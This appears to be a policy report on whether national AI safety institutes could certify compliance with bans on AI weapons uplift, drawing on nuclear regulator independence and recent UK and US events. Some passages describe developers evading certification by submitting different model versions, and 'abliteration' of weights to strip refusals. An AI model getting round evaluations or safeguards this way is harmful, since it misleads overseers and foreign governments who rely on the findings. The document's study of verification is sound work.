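# National AI safety institutes as certifiers of compliance with bans on AI weapons assistance

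## What would a national AI institute certify, and for whom?

National AI safety institutes are government bodies that study the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models, and test them for dangerous abilities. Britain set up the first in November 2023, and the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Canada had their own within about a year. Much of their work examines whether a model could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, or carry out a serious cyberattack. So far they have mostly reported to their own governments, to the developers and, in edited form, to the public.

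Suppose states agreed that no AI model under their jurisdiction may give people meaningful help with weapons. Each state would then need someone to certify to the others that its models comply. The institutes are the obvious candidates, since they already employ testers and see some models before release. But good research alone would not convince a rival government. The first difficulty is defining what the institutes would certify.

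### Uplift, capability and safeguards

A ban needs something to measure. Weapons uplift is the added ability a person gains from an AI model, over other available tools, to make or use a weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. One simple way to write it down is

uplift = p₁ − p₀

where p₁ is the chance that a person with a given training and budget completes the task with the model and everything else to hand, and p₀ is the chance with everything else alone. An uplift ban is then a rule that states must not allow models under their jurisdiction to give uplift above an agreed threshold.

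A model's compliance can depend on whether that threshold is defined in percentage points or as a ratio. Suppose a novice succeeds 2% of the time without the model and 5% of the time with it. The model raises the success rate by only three percentage points, but multiplies it by two and a half. It would comply with a treaty that forbids a rise of five points but violate one that forbids a doubling.

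The baseline is even harder to set because "other available tools" now include other AI models. If p₀ counts them, then ten equally capable models each give almost no uplift over the remaining nine. Every state could truthfully clear every model, even though the novice is far better off than before any of them existed. If p₀ includes only non-AI tools, such as textbooks and a search engine, this problem disappears, but a state may then have to ban a model that adds nothing to what anyone can download elsewhere. Still, counting other AI models seems to defeat the purpose of the ban, so states would probably need a baseline without AI.

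What a model can do also differs from what reaches its users. A model may have learned enough microbiology to guide someone through growing a pathogen and still not do it, because its developer trained it to refuse, filters its answers, monitors accounts and closes suspicious ones. These measures, called safeguards, restrict use of the capability but don't remove it.

So a certifier could state either that a model is not capable of giving uplift, or that it does not give uplift as its developer runs it. The first statement stays more or less true even if thieves copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), though later training or better tools can add capability. The second is true only while the safeguards hold, so it gives very little assurance about a model whose weights anyone can download, since users can strip the safeguards out. A no-uplift finding, meaning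 a certifier's conclusion that a given model, tested in a given way, stays below the agreed threshold, would have to specify which statement it supports.

### Testing is not certifying

People who discuss AI oversight often confuse testing, auditing and licensing, which require different powers. A tester measures something, such as the share of virology questions a model answers correctly, and need not judge whether the result is acceptable. An auditor checks someone else's claims or procedures against a standard, for example by checking whether a developer ran the tests it said publicly that it had run. A licensing authority grants permission, so it needs the legal power to refuse.

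*AI Certification* (2021) defines certification as "the attestation that a product, process, person, or organization meets specified criteria". It is meant to close a gap in knowledge between insiders, who can see whether the criteria are met, and outsiders, who can't. Under an uplift ban, the outsiders are foreign governments, and the certifier formally tells them that a state's models comply.

An institute's job depends on who will rely on its findings. A British minister who doubts a test report can call in the testers and ask what they left out, but a foreign ministry has only the report unless someone has given it a reason to trust the testers.

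### What the law already requires

The duty not to help people build these weapons is much older than modern AI. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states to help other states acquire biological weapons, and requires them to prohibit and prevent anyone under their jurisdiction from developing or producing such weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans assistance more broadly. No party may help anyone, in any way, to do what the convention forbids, and each party must extend its prohibitions to private persons and companies through its own criminal law. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every UN member to have and enforce laws against non-state actors who try to make or acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and against those who assist or finance them.

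The duty to prohibit assistance arguably already covers AI models. A government would struggle to show it had met that duty if it did nothing about a company on its territory that it knew was selling a model that teaches people to make nerve agents. But criminal laws on assistance usually apply only to people who help knowingly, and a developer doesn't know when its model answers a stranger's question. None of these texts defines how much help is too much, either.

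The three texts also leave gaps. Resolution 1540 does not list radiological weapons, and none of the three deals with cyberattacks. Broadly, the 2001 Budapest Convention on cybercrime requires its parties to make it a crime to produce or sell programs designed mainly for breaking into computers, but a general-purpose model is not designed mainly for that.

No treaty yet appears to explicitly mention AI assistance with weapons. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and excludes national defence.

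The older instruments offer three precedents for checking compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an international inspectorate in The Hague, while the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Under Resolution 1540, states report on their own laws to a committee of the Security Council. National AI certifiers with no international body supervising them would most resemble the 1540 arrangement.

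### The calls of autumn 2026

In September 2026, leaders of 20 states and the president of the European Commission endorsed a short statement, which the President of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked for mandatory testing before release, and for UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and "enable verification". The first published list of names included nobody from the United States, China, Britain or France.

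The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. In its text, which appears as the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promise to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to misuse "in the cyber and CBRN domains", and to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They also commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, overseen by those authorities and with independent outside evaluation. In outline, this is fairly close to a system of national certifiers.

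Under the Paris Call, developers agree to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and consistently with existing practices, which leaves them a lot of room. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, and that the signatories set no shared risk limits. Without a shared limit, a certifier has no standard to certify against.

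Versions of the declaration differ on whether verification is among the areas where signatories want immediate results. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch text add "and verification" to the same sentence. Support for the declaration has grown. The Canadian text lists six governments and the Dutch one nine, and by 23 November President Macron was counting 18 heads of state and government, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

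At a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risk. He said it should include common approaches to testing and "independent evaluation and oversight of advanced AI models", and he wanted states to develop it within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that states should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks. He said aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned trust because governments held their makers to account (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to push for the framework.

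### From the developer to a foreign government

If a ban came into force with a threshold and a named certifier in each state, a developer would give its model to the national institute. The institute would test the model and write a finding, which the government would turn into a formal declaration. Other governments would then decide whether to believe the declaration.

A developer can undermine certification by submitting an earlier version of the model, or one with stricter safeguards than customers will get. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, see this as one of three main difficulties when one country evaluates another's model, along with keeping the process secure for both parties and having evaluations that work. They suggest using a sealed area of a computer chip that runs only code both sides have approved, which could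 show whether the model under test is the one in service. However, they doubt that existing chips would withstand attack by a well-resourced state.

A developer can also choose not to declare a model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two parts. States would have to check that declared models are what their owners claim and that the test results for them are right. They would then have to check that known data centres account for all their computing and that no secret data centres exist. A national institute that tests only the models that companies submit does at most the first part.

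An institute's false statements would most likely come from honest error. Its testers may fail to draw out an ability that a determined user would find. The test may also measure the wrong thing. Baker and colleagues warn that even a well-verified score below a limit does not show whether the limit addresses the danger. How well the institutes can measure uplift is a large, separate question.

The government can then delay an awkward finding, shorten it, or declare compliance despite it. Even a true declaration may become false within months if the developer updates the model, somebody finds a way round the safeguards, or the weights leak. The Paris signatories acknowledged one such risk, "abliteration", which means altering a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests.

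A state lies only when its government knowingly signs a false certificate. But any other step in the certification process can fail while ministers act in good faith, and a foreign reader can't tell from the certificate whether the government lied or was itself misinformed.

### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) is the most developed proposal for a layer above the national bodies. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions and would not normally inspect companies or models.

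The model comes from civil aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes how international bodies in these fields monitor whether states adopt good rules and sometimes whether they enforce them. It contrasts this with inspecting large data centres, which would be more intrusive.

The scheme would go roughly like this:

1. States with leading AI industries set up regulators, help other states build similar ones, and work towards agreement on minimum standards.
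2. A group of aligned states founds the international organisation, which writes standards for data centres, AI companies and national regulators.
3. Each state puts the standards into its own law. One version uses licences for companies, for large data centres, and for models whose training takes more than, for example, 10²⁴ arithmetic operations.
4. The organisation examines each state: has it adopted the rules, and can it reliably enforce them? A state that passes gets a certificate.
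5. Certified states refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified states, and may refuse to export advanced chips to them.

The last step provides the enforcement. Trager and colleagues also suggest requiring states to write the trade restrictions into domestic law before they can be certified. Punishing a violator normally takes political will, and each state would rather leave it to the others. If the restrictions are already law, punishment happens by default and stopping it takes effort. They acknowledge that such an agreement would be harder to launch and could unravel if a few large markets left.

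The main reason not to send international inspectors into the companies is to protect secrets. Inspectors with enough access to judge a frontier model would learn how to build one, and rival states would want their own people on the inspection team. Under jurisdictional certification, only the home regulator has that access. Trager and colleagues think that some standards, such as how to check whether a model gives instructions for terrorism, may require little proprietary knowledge. That is encouraging for an uplift ban, but they also include specific ways of using AI to cause harm among the information that could spread through standards.

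Under an uplift ban, then, the organisation would certify a country such as Britain or Japan, and that country's own body would still make the no-uplift finding on each model. This seems a real improvement on national declarations alone, since an outsider would have examined the country's laws, staff and enforcement record. But the organisation would not check the finding itself, so a state with excellent laws and capable testers could pass the examination and still give a false account of its most valuable model.

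The proposal's partial answer is to have the international organisation monitor companies directly when the state concerned requests it. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who compared his inspectors to an elevator company. If the sign said that the owner of the house had done the inspection, Blix said, "maybe there wouldn't be the same credibility". But the states most likely to request monitoring are small ones without their own regulator, and most frontier developers are elsewhere. Trager and colleagues concede that making it compulsory for other states would be controversial.

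The scheme also covers only civilian AI. A model that a government builds for its military or intelligence services falls outside it.

### The bodies that exist, and four tests for them

Whichever arrangement states chose, a national or regional body would make the finding on each model, and none of the existing ones was designed to do that.

| Body | Founded | Parent | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
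| AISI, the UK AI Security Institute (AI Safety Institute until February 2025) | 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Ministerial decision, no founding statute |
| CAISI, United States (first the US AI Safety Institute; renamed CAISSI by October 2026) | 2023 | Department of Commerce | Executive decision, no founding statute |
| EU AI Office | 2024 | European Commission | Commission decision; powers under the EU AI Act |
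| Cyberspace Administration of China | 2011 | Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission of the Communist Party | Cybersecurity Law and later rules on generative AI |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | Government decision, no founding statute |
| Korea AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Ministry of Science and ICT | Government decision; later the AI Basic Act |
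| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Government decision, no founding statute |

The Cyberspace Administration is a regulator with a much wider remit than AI, and the EU AI Office has enforcement powers over developers. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has neither role. It describes itself as a research organisation within its ministry whose purpose is to inform governments, and it reports £66 million a year in funding, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before their release. It is probably as well equipped as any of the institutes. Its resources suggest that a research body can get far without a founding statute, but they do not yet show whether a foreign government should take its word.

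To certify compliance with a ban on AI weapons assistance, an institute seems to need independence, access and competence. It is independent if no one with a stake in the answer, such as a minister or a developer, can appoint, fund, instruct or dismiss the people who give it. Access depends on what the institute can make a developer hand over, including unannounced models and versions without safeguards, and on whether it can insist when the developer refuses. It is competent if its people and methods are good enough that a finding of no uplift means the uplift is absent, not just that the testers missed it.

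The remaining test is whether the institute is free to report unwelcome results. An institute that is formally independent, has full access and measures well can still be useless to other states if a minister must approve the release of findings against a national champion.

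## What do nuclear safety rules require of an independent regulator?

Nuclear power has the most detailed international rules on separating the body that inspects an industry from the body that promotes it. States agreed on most of these rules after the 1986 accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, which sent fallout across borders and gave governments a reason to care how well their neighbours inspected reactors.

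### The rule and its parts

The main treaty, the 1994 *Convention on nuclear safety*, covers civil nuclear power plants on land. Article 8(1) requires each party to set up a regulatory body with adequate authority, competence, money and staff. Article 8(2) requires "an effective separation between the functions of the regulatory body" and those of any organisation that promotes or uses nuclear energy.

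The article requires regulation to be separate from the promotion of nuclear power, but it doesn't specify which ministry the regulator must belong to. A government can therefore keep its regulator inside the ministry that promotes nuclear power and argue that separating the two departments is enough, as Japan did for years.

The convention does not define "effective", but the safety standards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear cooperation and inspection, are more detailed. The IAEA's *Organization, Management and Staffing of the Regulatory Body for Safety* calls for a regulator that is established in law, independent, fully resourced and technically competent. The core text, Requirement 4 of the IAEA standard GSR Part 1, obliges governments to ensure that the regulator is effectively independent in its safety decisions and functionally separate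 from anyone whose interests could unduly influence them. The regulator must be free from political and economic pressure, have access to the highest levels of government, and be able to deal directly with foreign regulators. The government may not give it any task that conflicts with safety. Under GSR Part 1, however, the regulator is still part of the state.

European Union law is stricter on some points. A 2014 directive forbids nuclear regulators from taking instructions from promoters of nuclear energy and gives them their own budget allocations. It also lets them release safety information without clearance from any other body, unless the release would harm an overriding interest such as security.

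Taken together, and with national practice added, effective separation has six parts:

1. A statute creates the regulator and sets its duties, so a minister cannot abolish or redirect it with a memo.
2. The regulator has a budget that the promoting ministry cannot cut.
3. Its heads serve fixed terms, and nobody can dismiss them for an unwelcome decision.
4. It employs enough experts to reach a conclusion without relying on the industry's.
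5. It can stop the activity. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety* defines a regulatory body as one with legal authority to grant licences, and requires a system of enforcement that includes suspending and revoking them.
6. It can publish its safety findings without anyone's permission.

The third part comes mostly from national law. Neither Article 8 nor Requirement 4 sets terms of office or grounds for dismissal, so a government can fire its chief regulator without clearly breaching either text.

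### The United States splits its Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting and regulating civil nuclear power. In the mid-1960s, its experts updated an estimate of the damage from a severe reactor accident and got much worse figures. The commission did not release the work until 1973.

In 1974, Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The promotion of nuclear power went to a separate agency, which soon became part of the Department of Energy. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) explains that the split was meant to avoid a conflict of interest. Five commissioners run the NRC for staggered five-year terms, with no more than three from one party. By statute, the president may remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

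Four years after the NRC opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter's commission of inquiry found that some of the Atomic Energy Commission's promotional philosophy still influenced how the NRC regulated. Many NRC staff had come from the old agency and kept their habits under the new statute.

### Japan's regulator inside the ministry

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between regulatory and promotional jobs. Japan could claim to have separated the two functions because the safety agency had its own staff and duties.

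In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut its power, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament set up an independent inquiry, which in July 2012 called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. The regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cause a total loss of power, but the regulators did not make TEPCO act. The regulators had also told operators they did not need to plan for a long blackout, then asked the operators to write the justification. The inquiry found that the regulators lacked the expertise to challenge the companies.

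Japan set up its Nuclear Regulation Authority in September 2012. It is attached to the environment ministry but makes decisions independently, and the prime minister needs the Diet's consent to appoint its five commissioners. A "no-return rule" restricts its staff from going back to ministries that promote nuclear power. In November 2024 the authority refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. This was its first refusal under the rules it wrote after Fukushima.

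### The American regulator since 2025

The NRC still has its statute, its five seats and its licensing power, but it has lost much of its independence since January 2025.

The NRC historically worked largely outside White House oversight (Michigan Public, 2025). In February 2025, President Trump ordered independent agencies to submit significant rules to the White House for review. Camacho reports that a draft rule now becomes public only after the NRC and the White House agree on it, and that if they can't agree, the president decides. Outsiders therefore have no way of knowing what the NRC first wanted.

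A second order, in May 2025, required the NRC to revise its regulations comprehensively within 18 months and to set fixed deadlines for licensing decisions. The revision was to balance safety concerns with the benefits of nuclear energy for the economy and national security, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). This gives the regulator part of the job of promoting nuclear energy.

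Three weeks later the White House dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson by email. ProPublica found that no president had fired an NRC commissioner before. The president's team said that organisations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction". Hanson called the dismissal illegal.

The Energy Department, which promotes nuclear power, also gained influence inside the regulator. Seth Cohen, a lawyer at the department, sits on the committee that steers the NRC's reforms. At a meeting in 2025 he told colleagues to "assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do", according to records that ProPublica reviewed. Two department officials told Camacho that its main representative at the NRC has not told commissioners how to vote on any specific item. He may not need to, since two Democratic commissioners told a Senate committee that they might lose their jobs at any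 time if they crossed the president. One NRC official told ProPublica that staff "think twice" before raising something the industry or the White House would dislike.

Staff losses may do as much harm as the orders. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that the NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). Meanwhile, the agency's workload has grown. In a September letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), two senior Democrats in Congress counted 27 rulemakings under the May order and asked to see every formal dissent that NRC staff had filed against the changes.

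The content of the rules is under revision too. NRC staff have proposed cutting direct inspection hours at power plants by 38% and security inspection hours by about half, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026). ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026) reports that in July the commission proposed dropping its requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", a principle that regulators around the world have adopted.

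Not all of this is evidence of capture. Many people who favour nuclear power thought the old NRC was too slow, and in 2024 Congress passed a bipartisan law to speed up licensing. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, denies that the agency has compromised on safety. *'Independence does not mean isolation'* (Acharya 2026) takes its title from what Nieh told an energy conference in June. An independent regulator might have made some of the same changes, but outsiders can no longer easily tell which ones. A foreign government reading a certificate from an AI safety institute would have the same difficulty.

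### *Trump v. Slaughter*

On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court removed much of the legal basis for independent agencies in the United States. The president had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without alleging any of the causes listed in the statute. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the justices held by six votes to three that the restriction on removing her was unconstitutional. They overruled what remained of a 1935 precedent that had protected members of such commissions.

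The ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* covers only the Federal Trade Commission, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes similar protections at dozens of other agencies as "on precarious legal footing". Justice Sotomayor's dissent named the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) among the bodies likely to come under the president's control, according to *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026). On the same day, the Court upheld removal protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Fed's distinct history, which a new AI agency would lack.

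The ruling may force the US Congress to choose between a certifier that can keep a model off the market and one whose head the president can't dismiss. The Court's argument rests on executive power, which an agency uses when it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies or takes them to court. A certifier that could block a model would almost certainly use such power, so the president could fire its heads at will. The Court left some room to protect the heads of bodies that exercise no executive power, and a body that only tested models and published the results might qualify. Its case for protection would be weaker if its findings were also formal statements to foreign governments, since diplomacy is the president's business.

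The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also require a minimum number of members, or a supermajority vote, before a commission may act. These rules would suit a certifier well. If the president fired the members who objected, the commission could lose its quorum and the power to issue certificates. Foreign governments would then receive no certificate, which is better than receiving a false one. Losing a quorum would be more harmful at a reactor regulator, because it would delay all its work, including new safety rules.

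### What peer review can force

The IAEA organises Integrated Regulatory Review Service missions, in which senior regulators from other countries check whether a national regulator meets IAEA standards. The host state requests the mission, and its regulator first assesses itself. The visiting team then spends about two weeks interviewing staff, reading documents and watching inspections. It makes recommendations where the state falls short of a requirement, adds milder suggestions, and notes good practices. A second team usually visits a few years later to see what has changed.

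IAEA reviews of nuclear regulators routinely cover independence. The report of the IAEA (2024) mission to Britain has a section on it. The IAEA has also had its own internal safety regulator reviewed, and the review team told it to consider formalising its arrangements for continued independence, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time*.

A review mission comes only by invitation, although EU law requires member states to invite one at least every ten years. It has no enforcement powers, so it can't fine a government, reinstate a dismissed commissioner or close a reactor, and the host can keep its report confidential. The convention's review meetings, held about every three years, work in much the same way. States report on themselves and answer each other's questions. The pressure comes from embarrassment and from domestic critics who can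 quote the findings. This pressure can help a regulator that wants more money from its finance ministry, but it does little to stop a government that has decided to take control of the regulator.

Missions can also misjudge a regulator's independence. In 2007 an IAEA team reviewed Japan's safety agency and judged it effectively independent of the ministry's energy department, suggesting only that the law could make this clearer. The Fukushima accident happened less than four years later. The Diet inquiry then described collusion that worked through careers and habits of deference, which are much harder to see in a two-week visit than the sound organisation chart the reviewers had looked at.

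### Does independence make reactors safer?

There is little direct evidence that an independent regulator makes nuclear power safer. Chernobyl and Fukushima happened under regulators that were not independent, but Three Mile Island happened under one that formally was. Serious accidents are too rare to separate the effect of independence from that of reactor design, training or luck. The United States has had no serious nuclear accident since 1979, and ProPublica reports that many experts credit strict regulation and an intense safety culture. But the American industry also set up its own inspection body in 1979, which may deserve some of the credit.

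There is better evidence that independence changes decisions. Japan's new regulator refused Tsuruga 2, and it is hard to imagine the old agency doing so. Still, formal independence does not guarantee that a regulator will put safety first. In 2001 NRC staff wanted to close the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year to look for cracks, but the NRC, with no interference from a president or minister, let it run until mid-February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, down to a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had delayed the shutdown largely to spare the owner expense.

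Formal independence seems close to necessary for a regulator to be believed, but it is clearly not enough to make the regulator good. The inspector general's report on Davis-Besse points to another benefit of the American system, which is that a second watchdog inside the agency could find the failure and publish it.

### How far the analogy holds

A little over 400 power reactors operate in the world. Reactors stay in one place, and major changes to them take years and usually need approval. The NRC can station inspectors permanently at every American plant. An AI developer can update a model within weeks and serve it from several countries at once, so a ministry can undermine an AI certifier much more by delaying its findings than it could a nuclear regulator. Withholding a finding on a reactor for two months is an inconvenience, but in that time an AI model may have gained millions of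 users and been succeeded by a new one. An AI certifier therefore needs a deadline for publishing its findings as well as the right to publish them.

A more serious difference is that nuclear safety rules protect against accidents, and the country with the reactor usually suffers most from one. Its government may be careless or too friendly with the industry, but it doesn't want a meltdown. A state may, however, gain from breaking a treaty. Under an uplift ban, a government could clear a leading company's model to keep the company ahead of foreign rivals, and much of the risk would fall on other countries. Separating the certifier from the ministry that promotes AI would not help if the whole cabinet wanted the false certificate.

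Governments have never relied on each other's national regulators to confirm that nuclear material is not being diverted to weapons, even though the nuclear field has the best rules on regulatory independence. Instead, the IAEA sends its own inspectors, who take independent measurements to verify the accounts that national authorities keep.

An uplift ban falls somewhere between the two cases. It concerns help to members of the public, and a terrorist who uses an American model to learn how to grow a pathogen may well attack Americans, so the government has strong reasons of its own to want honest testing for biological weapons. Its interest is weaker where the likely victims are abroad, as with a cyberattack on a rival's banks. The nuclear independence rules should therefore be more useful for the biological part of the ban than for parts that mainly protect people abroad.

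### A checklist for an AI body

The first six lines below are tests for an AI certifier, adapted from the nuclear rules. The last three cover deadlines, internal watchdogs and contact with foreign governments. A foreign government should probably worry most about failures on removal and publication, because these let a ministry change the certifier's finding without leaving a record. Most of the AI institutes fail the first test because they have no founding statute.

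| Part | The body passes if | Warning from the nuclear cases |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Only the legislature can abolish it or change its duties, and none of its duties is to promote AI | The US order to balance safety with economic benefits |
| Budget | Its money comes from a separate appropriation or from fees fixed by law | Where the promoter controls the budget, it can punish a finding without overruling it |
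| Appointment and removal | Its heads serve fixed terms, and dismissal requires a stated cause that a court can review | Hanson's dismissal by email |
| Expertise | Its own staff can repeat and challenge the developer's tests, and cannot move straight back to a promoting ministry | Japanese regulators who asked operators to write the justification |
| Power to stop | It can block or suspend a model, or at least refuse a certificate that the model legally needs | The delay at Davis-Besse, where the regulator had the power and held back |
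| Publication | It can release findings without clearance, and any security deletions are visible as deletions | The accident study that the Atomic Energy Commission held back until 1973 |
| Deadline | It must publish a finding, or its reasons for having none, within a fixed number of days | The White House review that keeps draft NRC rules from the public |
| Internal dissent | Staff can record disagreement, and an inspector outside the chain of command can investigate and publish | NRC staff who think twice before they object |
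| Foreign contact | It can speak directly to its foreign counterparts and must accept regular peer review | The 2007 mission to Japan, which shows that review alone is not enough |

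## Who controls the institutes, and what protects them from ministers?

Ministers control almost all of the AI institutes, because a government that set up an institute by its own decision can also rename, redirect or close it. The British and American institutes are in much the same legal position, but in 2026 the White House used its control repeatedly, while British ministers, as far as outsiders can tell, mostly left theirs alone.

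### A British directorate with no law of its own

AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no separate legal existence, so in law its findings are the department's. In February 2025 the minister in charge, Peter Kyle, renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Parliament had no vote on this because there was no statute to amend. The change narrowed AISI's work to weapons and crime, which brought it closer to the subject of a ban on AI weapons assistance, but a minister could also remove weapons from its work by press release.

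AISI's staff have some protection as civil servants. The law requires departments to appoint them on merit, their code requires them to give honest and impartial advice, and employment law makes it slow to dismiss them. Moving a tester who displeases a minister to another job is much easier, though, and no law gives AISI's director a fixed term.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) lists Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, as its interim director. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Her second job probably helps AISI get the government's attention. But a foreign government would notice that one of the people running the tests also works for the prime minister, the politician with the most to lose from a bad result.

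The department funds AISI from its own budget and is also responsible for helping the British AI industry grow. AISI mentions long-term funding commitments, but ministers made them and could withdraw them.

No law protects AISI's right to publish. It publishes a good deal, and freedom of information law applies to it because it is part of a government department. But that law's exemptions for national security, commercial secrets and relations with other states would probably cover most information from a weapons test. A minister could lawfully withhold a finding without anyone outside knowing it existed.

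### The promised British law

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. That November, Kyle said a bill would also make AISI an arm's-length body, which a minister funds and oversees but does not run day to day. No such law is in force, and in November 2026 AISI still had no legal power to make companies share their models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that giving it that power would take legislation.

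Cavanaugh and Camilleri want ministers to widen AISI's job to include helping to build Britain's AI assurance industry, the firms that test AI systems and vouch for them. They argue that no other public body is better placed to do this, and they may well be right. But a duty to help British firms win business would give AISI a promotional role, the kind of role that the nuclear rules are meant to keep separate from the regulator.

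Arm's-length status alone wouldn't protect an institute much, since a minister usually still appoints the chair and sets the budget. A better model is Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which judges whether the government is on course to meet its own fiscal rules. A 2011 statute gives the office complete discretion over how it does its job and a right to the information it needs. The chancellor needs the consent of a House of Commons committee to appoint or dismiss its leaders. Since 2024, the office has also been able to report uninvited when the government announces large tax or spending measures without asking for a forecast. An AI institute with these protections would satisfy much of the checklist, although it would have to handle far more secret material than the budget office does.

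### The American institute loses two directors

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. In April 2026 the department hired Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run it. Burns started on a Monday and the White House forced him out that Thursday, according to Washington Post sources quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes the removal to his ties to Anthropic. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and the defence secretary had declared it a supply chain risk.

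The Commerce Department gave a milder account, indicating that it chose someone else while Burns was still going through onboarding (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). There was a respectable reason to object to Burns, since anyone who had just left Anthropic would have a conflict of interest in testing its models. But the White House did not have to give that reason or any other.

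The replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. In April, a Commerce Department spokesman introduced Fall as CAISI's "next Director", and the statement, as Mitchell quotes it, mentions no time limit. Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official then said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. Commerce expected to name a permanent head within weeks but had not done so by early November.

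### The June halt on publishing

While Fall was still director, CAISI lost control over its publications. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order under which developers can choose to give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before wider release. The order also assigned the Treasury, the National Security Agency and another security agency to develop a classified benchmark for cyber abilities, meaning a test whose questions, scoring or results are secret. About a week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations while the order took effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the report, names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials. CAISI could still test models and share the results inside government.

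Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, protested in a letter that his office released on 30 June (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, rather than to the Commerce secretary, who formally oversees CAISI. He asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He based his case on competition with China and did not argue that testers should be free from White House control. He argued that published findings help American developers and benchmark makers, and that CAISI had exposed serious security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

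The halt was not complete. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists among its news items an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, after the halt. CAISI also still publishes guidance on methods, including a draft on how to evaluate the uplift that AI gives, which NIST says is open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

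That draft could be useful to every certifier. But the GLM-5.2 assessment raises the possibility that CAISI can publish findings on Chinese models but must withhold those on American ones. Other governments would then get its findings only on models it would never have to certify.

### A new name and a line to the White House

In September Trump ordered all federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" or "SI" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). By October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. This second renaming in 16 months changed its work little.

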